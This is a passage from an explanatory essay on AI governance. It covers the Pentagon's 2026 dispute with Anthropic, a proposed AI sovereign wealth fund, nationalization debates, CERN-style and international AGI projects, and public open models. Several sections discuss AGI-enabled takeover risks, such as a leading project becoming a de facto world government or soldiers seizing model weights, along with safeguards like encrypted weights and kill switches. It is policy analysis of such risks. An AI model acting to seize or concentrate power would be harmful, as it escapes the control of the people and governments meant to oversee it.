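Other governments face fewer obstacles. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese AI company that refused would have little hope of winning in court.

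### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude is the best-documented case of a government pressing an AI laboratory over military use. The facts below come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing laws weren't written to address.

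On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and cutting it off from the Pentagon's contractors. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

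Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency would stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court found that Anthropic couldn't access Claude once it was running on a national security system, couldn't see how the Pentagon used it, and could enforce the two restrictions only through a contract. The Pentagon remained free to choose a different supplier.

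A second court reached a different result. The Pentagon had also acted under a 2018 procurement law, which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On September 25 that court ruled 2–1 for the government (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

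Katsas's concern resembles the worry about secret loyalties. An army that depends on a model has good reason to ask what its maker might build into the next version. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also warned that Anthropic might add new restrictions later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's executives are unelected, and a private company that decides how a democracy may defend itself has a lot of power, but canceling the contract would have dealt with that. The ban on unrelated business with contractors is harder to explain as a precaution, and the government was still discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, months later.

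On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September decision would give the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

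An "all lawful uses" contract protects people only as well as the law does. American agencies can already buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and capable AI could turn millions of those records into a file on every citizen. A congressional ban on this would be much better than relying on the conscience of whichever company has the contract, because it would apply to every supplier and its authority would come from voters instead of a company's terms of service.

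### Half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the AI companies. In his opinion article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates should benefit humanity. On June 18, 2026, he introduced a bill to collect the public's share.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports his estimate that this would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion. The fund would aim to distribute 5% of its value a year, or about $350 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, that is about $1,030 each, which matches the "more than $1,000" in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*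 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year on direct payments and on things like health care, education and housing, but leaves the choice to Congress. It also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends, which most young technology companies don't pay. To provide $350 billion for the public, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get as much as the fund.

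The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold every year as training methods improved, which avoids the weakness of a fixed limit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that the definition would also cover Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo. The proposed payment is about $1,000 a year, not $1,000 a month as the headline says.

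Companies would have to pay in newly issued shares, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* notes. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to the fund, so someone who had owned 10% of it would now own 5%. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

This matching rule would discourage investment. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, half of which belongs to the fund, and it sells $10 billion of new shares to buy chips. If the chips add $10 billion to its value, the fund's half is worth $505 billion and the new investors have $10 billion. The earlier private owners have $495 billion left, $5 billion less than before. They break even only if the chips add at least $20 billion. Someone who wants AI to slow down may like this result, but the rule would discourage safety research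 as much as everything else that companies pay for by selling stock.

The bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. Google could no longer fund its AI research with search profits, so its AI business would depend more on outside investors, whose money the matching rule would make more expensive. A ban on joint ventures with anyone who isn't a large AI company would seem to rule out formal ventures with universities and hospitals.

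### Who would cast the public's votes

Sanders insists on 50% because he wants the public to have power over decisions as well as income. The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including any special class that gives founders extra votes. With half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority but couldn't pass one alone. But many small shareholders don't vote, so the fund would usually get its way. It would also name as many directors as its votes allowed, and those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to the company.

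An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the votes and publish a quarterly record of them. The president would appoint its seven members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to the same party.

The bill would have the Senate majority leader draw up the candidate lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House draw up the lists for the other three. They would have to consult senior committee members from both parties about five of the seats, but not about the chair or vice chair. A party that held the presidency and both houses could therefore choose a friendly majority, although Sanders's office describes the candidates as "bipartisan names provided by Congress". The protection against dismissal may not last, since the Supreme Court has weakened such protections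 in recent years and President Trump has fired members of several commissions that had them.

A president who controlled this commission would have a blocking vote in every large American AI company and in the makers of their chips. That is a serious danger in a plan meant to take power away from a few people. To limit this danger, the bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. But this rule would probably also forbid a joint slowdown for safety. The commission could ask each company separately to be more careful, but each would still have a reason to refuse, because it would be racing the others.

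### Smaller stakes and mixed motives

Public ownership has supporters outside the left. At a meeting in June, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told Bernie Sanders that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies, though not 50% (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). The same week, President Trump said that public stakes could become almost "a partnership with the American public". Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds that would hold stakes in AI.

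Roll Call's "Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders" (June 2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, as WilmerHale noted in "The 2026 Midterms and AI", but Trump can still veto what they pass.

Small government stakes in companies can carry very different powers. In 2025 the U.S. government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board and a promise to vote with the directors on most matters. That gives it a share of any gains but little control. The same year it took a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company would cost taxpayers very little, but it could let one person veto the company's most important decisions without going through a commission.

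Any stake that pays the public also gives the government a reason to protect the companies' value. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while owning part of them. If a strict safety law reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 20%, everyone's payment would fall by about $200 a year. Voters might accept that, but every company that opposed the law would remind them of the loss. Altman may sincerely want to share the wealth, but OpenAI would also benefit if 340 million people wanted its shares to rise.

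### Taxing the proceeds

An ordinary tax transfers only income. The companies would keep the computers and model weights and still decide what to research, what to publish and whom to serve. For people who mainly want everyone to share in the benefits, this is an advantage because government officials gain no say over the research.

A profits tax could also avoid discouraging investment. Suppose the rate were 50%, and companies could deduct all their spending on chips immediately and get half of any loss refunded. The government would then in effect pay for half of every investment and receive half of the returns. In the earlier example, the company's owners would break even if $10 billion of chips added $10 billion of value, rather than needing to add $20 billion.

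Reason notes that most businesses people think of as AI companies don't yet make a profit, so this tax would raise little money at first, and the refunds could make it lose money for years. Stock, by contrast, gives the public a share of the expected profits now. Companies can also move profits on paper to countries with lower taxes, which is harder to do with shares the Treasury already holds.

A tax on AGI companies would not stop a company or a president from misusing AGI. It could also cause the intelligence curse. Still, research on oil suggests that government ownership of the companies would be riskier for democracy than taxing them, although oil is a very different industry.

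### The argument over nationalization

In May 2026 two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, argued for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026) summarizes their reasons in *Who should own AI?* but disagrees with most of them. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which governments control tightly because it can produce bombs as well as electricity. They also think that if whole economies depend on a few companies, those companies will turn their wealth into political power. Finally, they argue that the public deserves a share of the returns because it paid for much of the early research and produced the training data.

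Khanna, a columnist for Singapore's *Straits Times*, replies that inspectors can guard uranium but not code that has already spread to millions of laptops. He also thinks state laboratories would be slower and less inventive. He accepts that the argument is strongest for the companies that build frontier models and much weaker for chipmakers and the thousands of small firms that build applications.

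His point about code applies mainly to models that are already public. A government could still take over the data centers that train the next ones. The claim about slowness is also a weaker objection than it seems, since some supporters of nationalization want AI to slow down. Their political argument has a bigger weakness. It holds that wealth concentrated in five companies is dangerous because it can turn into political power, but nationalization would give those companies to people who already have political power.

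Adam Thierer opposes every form of nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization. He argues that competition between firms shows which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and uses deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is good for most products but weaker for AGI. Competition can show which chatbot people like best, but trial and error doesn't work when an error could be a disaster that nobody recovers from.

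David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said that AI is more likely to lead to George Orwell's *1984* than to *The Terminator*, because people in power could use it to control what everyone else sees. The administration he advises later demanded that Anthropic give up its restriction on surveillance. The demand covered only lawful uses, but it makes his warning more persuasive.

### What could restrain a government with AGI

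Courts were the main check in the Anthropic case, but the first final ruling came six months after Trump's announcement. A government that used AGI to seize power might need much less time.

The case reached a court because Anthropic was a separate company, with its own lawyers, money and right to criticize the government. A scientist in a state laboratory would have a weaker case, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Whistleblower laws provide some protection, though Hastings-Woodhouse finds it unclear how well they would cover an AGI project. Nationalizing the laboratories would therefore remove some of the parties best able to sue the government.

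Congress can withhold funding, pass laws and hold hearings, but secrecy limits how many of its members know enough to object. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members saw information that most of their colleagues did not. Over the next three decades the committee became one of the strongest supporters of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee for AGI would need members from both parties, its own technical staff, and access to the same models the president uses. Congress would also have less power over the project's budget if the project could earn its own income.

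If a government runs one laboratory but leaves others in business, rival developers can check its power without relying on officials. A government monopoly removes that check, and the public must then depend on the officials and soldiers who run the system to refuse unlawful orders. They could do so, as officials in Berlin did in 1920, unless AI had already replaced them.

The history of nuclear weapons is discouraging. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge because many scientists and legislators didn't want generals to control the bomb. Eighty years later, an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. That authority is dangerous even though no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A president with sole authority over AGI could use it every day, against opponents at home as well as enemies abroad, and in ways that most people would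 never notice. The United States never required a second person's consent for a nuclear attack, but a state-run AGI project would need a rule that no one person can direct the most capable system alone. Congress would have to write that rule before the system existed, because afterwards whoever controlled the system would have the means to refuse to share control.

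## International and public research institutions

People who want an international AGI laboratory often call for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. One argument for such a laboratory is that a rule against any one person directing AGI would be harder to repeal if several countries had to agree. Another is that governments acting together could buy computers that no university can afford, and so keep AGI research within science.

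### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year. The convention limits CERN to fundamental research and closely related work, bars it from work for military purposes, and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN has about 25 member states. Each sends up to two delegates to the governing council, usually a scientist and an official, but has one vote. Many decisions need a simple majority, while some of the most important, such as appointing the director-general, need two thirds. Members contribute in proportion to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the annual budget of roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs but has the same vote as Estonia.

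CERN's staff are not allowed to take instructions from any government. The fewer than 3,000 staff members mostly build and run the machines, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists do most of the experiments and stay on their own universities' payrolls. This spreads out the choice of research questions even though one organization owns the equipment. It also allows replication. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the Higgs boson with separate detectors on the same accelerator, and both announced in July 2012 that they had found it.

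The publication rule can keep CERN's inventions open to everyone, but it doesn't let CERN control what companies do with them. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989, and in 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software. Nobody has owned the Web since, but a few American companies have built enormous businesses on it without CERN having any say.

### What would carry over to AI

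Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argued in early 2026 for a single European research center on CERN's model. They credit CERN's success to six features:

1. An international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It takes only public money, and no company, country or outside body such as the European Commission controls it.
3. Its council includes both scientific and political delegates.
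4. Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
5. It brings people, money and equipment together in one place.
6. Visiting researchers take what they learn back to their own institutions.

Most of CERN's model could work for AI. Governments could sign a treaty, pay for a site and invite visiting researchers. Two teams could share the computers and test each other's models, as CERN's ATLAS and CMS experiments check each other's results.

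The rules on publication and military work depend much more on the subject. The Higgs boson has no military or commercial use, so CERN's members lose nothing by publishing what they know about it. This is partly because of a choice the founders made. Early plans for a joint laboratory included nuclear reactors, but governments had military and industrial plans for those, so the organizers settled on accelerators. In 1957 six countries, most of them CERN members, created Euratom to develop nuclear power together. It was less successful than CERN, largely because its members preferred to build up their own nuclear industries. AGI would have military and commercial uses, as reactors do, and this is the best reason to doubt that governments could simply copy CERN.

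CERN's rules require it to avoid military work and to publish its results. CERN has never had to choose between the two, but an AI laboratory would have to. Publishing the weights of a good general model would let every army use them, and keeping the weights private to prevent this would mean no longer publishing its results.

Countries can easily accept equal votes on a particle accelerator, because the worst likely outcome is that it finds nothing. The United States would be very unlikely to give Estonia an equal vote on AGI. Stable funding wouldn't be enough either. Physicists have used the Large Hadron Collider since 2008 and plan to use it into the 2040s, but AI chips fall behind within a few years, so an AI laboratory would need a budget that kept growing.

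Even at CERN, cooperation between rivals has limits. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

### A public project that raced a company

Unlike CERN, the Human Genome Project had a determined commercial competitor. The project began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion effort to read all the DNA in a set of human chromosomes. The US government paid for most of it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, for much of the rest. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed that laboratories would put new DNA sequences online within about 24 hours, free for anyone to use.

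In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. Celera planned to sell access to its database and to patent some genes. In response, funders of the public Human Genome Project gave it more money, and its leaders moved the finish date forward from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft much sooner. Both sides announced drafts at the White House in June 2000.

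The public project's openness helped its competitor, Celera, which could download the public data and combine it with its own. The public scientists had no such access to Celera's data. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's draft depended heavily on theirs, but Celera's scientists denied this.

The public project still achieved its main aim. Customers had little reason to keep paying for data they could get free, and in 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions and released its data. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that the genes Celera had controlled, for at most about two years, attracted roughly 20 to 30% less later research and product development than genes that had been public from the start. So even a short private lead did lasting harm, which would presumably have been greater without a public competitor.

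The contest shows that an open project can keep a company from owning a scientific result, but it is a less encouraging precedent for AGI. The public side had about ten times Celera's budget, whereas AI companies now spend far more than any public laboratory. The genome was also a finite target, and its published sequence remains useful, whereas a public AI laboratory would have to catch up again with every new generation of models. Biologists could use the genome on an ordinary computer, but the people who benefit most from a powerful model are those who can run the most copies.

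### Two designs for a European center

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed the most detailed European version. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI* (2024), estimated that the project would need €30–35 billion over three years for competitive computing power. At the time, the EU's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, most of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year.

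At the July 2026 exchange rate, that budget is about $34–40 billion. If the center spent all of it on chips at $2 an hour, it could run about 650,000 to 760,000 of them continuously for three years. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is slightly more computing power than SpaceXAI, the smallest user among the five leading developers, was using in December 2025, and about 40% of what OpenAI was using. The plan would therefore have put Europe near the frontier, but not in the lead. It would also have cost seven or eight times as much per year as CERN.

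*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a center might operate. Its research structure would differ from CERN's. Program directors would have wide freedom to fund outside groups, as they do at DARPA, and in-house teams would do work that needed security or close collaboration. A board of member countries would keep ultimate control. One independent panel would check that the research served the center's mission, and another would review decisions to scale up or release models. The first members would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and other countries could have lesser kinds of membership.

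The two European designs differ most over independence. Petropoulos and colleagues would set up the center as a Joint Undertaking, an existing legal form under EU law, and let it accept money from companies, license technology and rent out spare computing power. Hoos and Irgens want public money only, under a treaty that keeps the center out of the Commission's control. Their design better protects against the kind of influence that tobacco companies had over academics. But treaties are slow. European governments took about two and a half years to get from a provisional agreement on CERN to a convention in force, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

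Funding the proposed center without companies would also be difficult. Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, has a budget of about €14.8 billion for 2026–27, according to The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda* (2026). The center would need more than twice that over three years.

### What the EU has paid for so far

The Commission's main program for AI in science is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. It started with €107 million. Breizh-info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) also mentions more than €3 billion a year by 2028, but that figure matches the Commission's target for AI spending across all of Horizon Europe and isn't RAISE's own budget. The €107 million is less than 1% of Horizon Europe's budget for two years, and would pay for about 9% of the $1.4 billion training run discussed earlier.

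At a summit in Dublin on October 15, 2026, RAISE opened a hub that EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes as a single place for researchers to find data, computing power and expertise. The Commission also began collecting pledges of in-kind help. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first contributors, who can offer help such as computing time, software licenses and access to advanced models. Pledges must go beyond the donor's direct commercial interests. This help is useful to researchers who need a model soon, but the companies keep the computers and model weights.

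The EU is spending more on buildings and machines. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes LUMI-AI, which six countries and the EU's supercomputing body are buying for a site in Finland. In July the Commission offered €10 billion toward seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of this was firmly committed at the time (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The Commission has called the gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens object that this is playing with words, and they have a point, because companies would build the gigafactories on seven sites, and a data center has no research program of its own.

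The closest thing to a European AI laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on December 2, 2026. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it will be a nonprofit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

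Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory would do open research into new designs, such as models of the physical world, and would get 100 million chip-hours a year. AI agents write the site's articles and no person reads them before publication, so the figure needs some caution. If it is right, the laboratory could run about 11,400 chips all year. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 150 times as many in December 2025.

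EFAI has some of the features on Hoos and Irgens's list, including the involvement of several governments and the use of public computers. Its funding is not purely public, and so far it is a partnership, not a treaty organization. If companies supply most of the money, it matters a lot whether they also choose the research questions.

### An international AGI project

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants scientists from many countries to work together on AGI itself. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed, he said he thought so. Robert Wright's newsletter, excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), quotes his wish for an "international CERN equivalent", where the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way" with help from philosophers, economists and others. He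 added that even the whole West acting alone would be "no use". Wright points out that the promise was easy to make because nobody expected all the competitors to agree. It also came without a budget, a list of members or a voting rule.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives all of these except the total budget, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

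The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. Members would buy shares in the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would stop training frontier models anywhere else. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets the initial limit on training outside the project at 10²⁷ operations, about the size of the $1.4 billion run. Members could exceed it only if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model couldn't automate much AI research.

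Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and promises not to violate their sovereignty. Those that didn't would lose all AI-related trade with members. China could join later, but not as a founder. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce. Several governments created Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Its temporary rules gave the American member about 61% of the votes, and the permanent rules that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. The United States accepted a smaller share of control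 over a technology it dominated, but it needed other countries to use the system because a satellite link is useless without someone at the other end. The owner of AGI might not need foreign customers in the same way.

### Who could outvote the United States

In MacAskill's plan, votes would go with shares, except that companies could own shares but not vote. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

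Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing its basic goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others, but it could veto any decision.

The requirement for two thirds of the votes might not restrain the United States. If companies bought the entire 23% of shares that carry no votes, the American 52% would be 67.5% of the voting shares, just over two thirds. Unless the treaty counted nonvoting shares in the total, only the rule about founders would then restrain it. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the vote share but doesn't repeat the rule about founders. This is presumably an oversight in a rough draft, but negotiators would need to correct it.

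MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides votes. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights so that unlocking them required six founders.

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 could do this. To share a secret number so that any two people can recover it, draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give each person one point on the line. Two points determine the line and reveal the secret, while one point alone fits every possible answer. If it should take six people, use the curve

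y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any six points determine the curve, and five reveal nothing about a₀. The secret would probably be the key that unlocks the weights.

This protects a model in storage, but the project has to decrypt the model to use it, and soldiers who seized a running data center might be able to copy the weights. The kill switches are for that situation, but they bring back the unilateralist's curse. If any one of nine leaders could shut the project down, and each had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. A mistaken shutdown is much less serious than a coup, so that risk may be acceptable. MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own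 chips.

### Would anyone join?

The other founders have a reason to join, since they would otherwise have little influence over American AGI. The United States would get help with the costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold their products, including the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill accepts that such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more believable if governments expected AI to soon improve explosively.

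An earlier attempt at an international monopoly failed. In June 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations authority own or control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onward. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused to give up its own research on those terms. MacAskill avoids this problem by starting with allies, but that leaves out the country most likely to race against the project.

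Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why it might still be better for a group of allied countries to build AGI than for one country or all countries to do so. If AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, because nobody else could resist it. If several governments shared control of the project, they could stop any one of them from turning it into a dictatorship. Including every government might weaken that protection. In a survey across 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part.

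But most of humanity would still have no real vote. By Pettit's standard, the project would dominate people in Nigeria or Brazil even if it treated them generously, since they couldn't do anything if the generosity stopped. MacAskill acknowledges the injustice but considers it necessary to get the United States to agree. Bostrom's alternative is for people in many countries to own shares in private AGI companies.

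MacAskill has also become less sure that his project is a good idea. According to Forethought, this is because AI research by AI may speed up progress less than he had expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may solve more of the alignment problem.

| Plan | Budget | Computing power | Members | Openness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations (Juijn and colleagues; Petropoulos and colleagues) | €30–35 billion over three years | One to five dedicated sites | EU countries and close partners | Open where that seems responsible | Several levels, with sensitive work in-house |
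| Hoos and Irgens | Public money guaranteed by treaty, no sum given | One center | Willing EU and like-minded countries | Visitors take knowledge home | Not discussed |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion | About 100 million chip-hours a year | Seven EU countries | Open research | — |
| MacAskill (Forethought) | Members buy shares | Runs perhaps 3 to 10 times as large as otherwise | Nine founders, others may join | Major vote needed to release weights | Encrypted weights, kill switches |

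The plans that involve the most computing power also involve the most secrecy. MacAskill's project would be international and public, but hardly open science. Even if it published every method, the treaty would forbid outsiders to repeat its work.

### Smaller public projects

Governments can also give many researchers computing power without running a laboratory. The United States began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers or for credits donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In September 2026 the program moved toward becoming permanent, with an operations center to coordinate these resources.

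In 2023, a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for NAIRR. Even if Congress had provided that money and NAIRR had spent it all on renting chips at $2 an hour, it would have paid for the continuous use of about 25,000 chips, shared among researchers across the country. Academics who have eight chips or fewer would benefit greatly. Such a system would fit Polanyi's picture of science well, since thousands of people could choose their own questions, but none of them could train a frontier model.

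Public institutions have also built complete models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing center released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages and excludes websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to use them. Training the larger version on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens), roughly one-eightieth as many as Grok 4 took.

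Apertus did about as well on general knowledge tests as Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size that Meta had released 14 months earlier, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming. It was much further behind the best closed models of the time.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3, discussed earlier, two months after Apertus came out. Olmo 3 is stronger for its size, with less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. Ai2 releases the data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million to build open models for science.

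Fully open models let outsiders check the developers' work, the kind of scrutiny Merton thought kept scientists honest. If Olmo gives a strange answer, a researcher can search the training data for the cause or retrain part of the model without the suspect text. Outsiders can't do this with closed models or with most open-weight models. Openness reduces performance somewhat, since a laboratory that publishes its data can't use text it has no right to share.

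### Too late, or one racer too many?

Critics of public laboratories expect them to trail the companies by generations, which seems right at the scale governments have funded so far. A year of EFAI's reported computing time comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, less than a third of what was used to train Grok 4. If training methods keep improving at the same rate, and EFAI's staff can learn or rediscover the improvements, a run that began in spring 2027 would get about six times as much from each operation as one in mid-2025. By devoting all its computing time to the run for a year, the laboratory could then finish a model somewhat better than Grok 4 in spring 2028, nearly three years after Grok 4 came out.

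A public laboratory that lags behind the leading companies could still try designs they ignore and train people who can advise regulators. To stop a company or a president from gaining a decisive lead, governments would have to spend on the scale that Juijn and colleagues proposed, and keep raising the amount.

Spending that much would create another competitor. In the simplest version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, when enmity between teams is at its maximum, a sixth team raises the risk of disaster from 80% to 83%. The model assumes that all teams draw their skill from the same range, so it exaggerates the effect of a weak newcomer. A team that doesn't mind who wins takes every precaution, and an international scientific laboratory might come close to this. But European politicians mostly defend these plans as a way to catch up with America and China, and a laboratory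 whose funders want it to win has the same reason as a company to skip precautions.

MacAskill's plan addresses the race by barring members from training frontier models anywhere else, which makes the public laboratory a monopoly. An open laboratory that didn't restrict its competitors would concentrate less power but might speed up their work, as the Human Genome Project helped Celera. Governments could reduce this problem by having a public laboratory focus on safety, testing and understanding, where published results help careful developers more than reckless ones, but the laboratory would then give up trying to build AGI first.

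### Inspectors before laboratories

A public laboratory might also distract governments from inspecting other laboratories. The usual model for such inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. Its inspectors count nuclear material, install cameras and take samples to check that countries aren't secretly making bombs. The agency's entire regular budget is under €1 billion a year, while the frontier laboratory in the Centre for Future Generations' plan would cost more than €10 billion a year.

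Inspection has a mixed record. Before 1991 the IAEA missed a large secret nuclear program in Iraq, partly because inspectors mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. In 1992 its samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but other governments still didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb. AI inspectors would also learn much less about what a model can do from a sample of its weights than nuclear inspectors learn about a reactor from a sample of plutonium.

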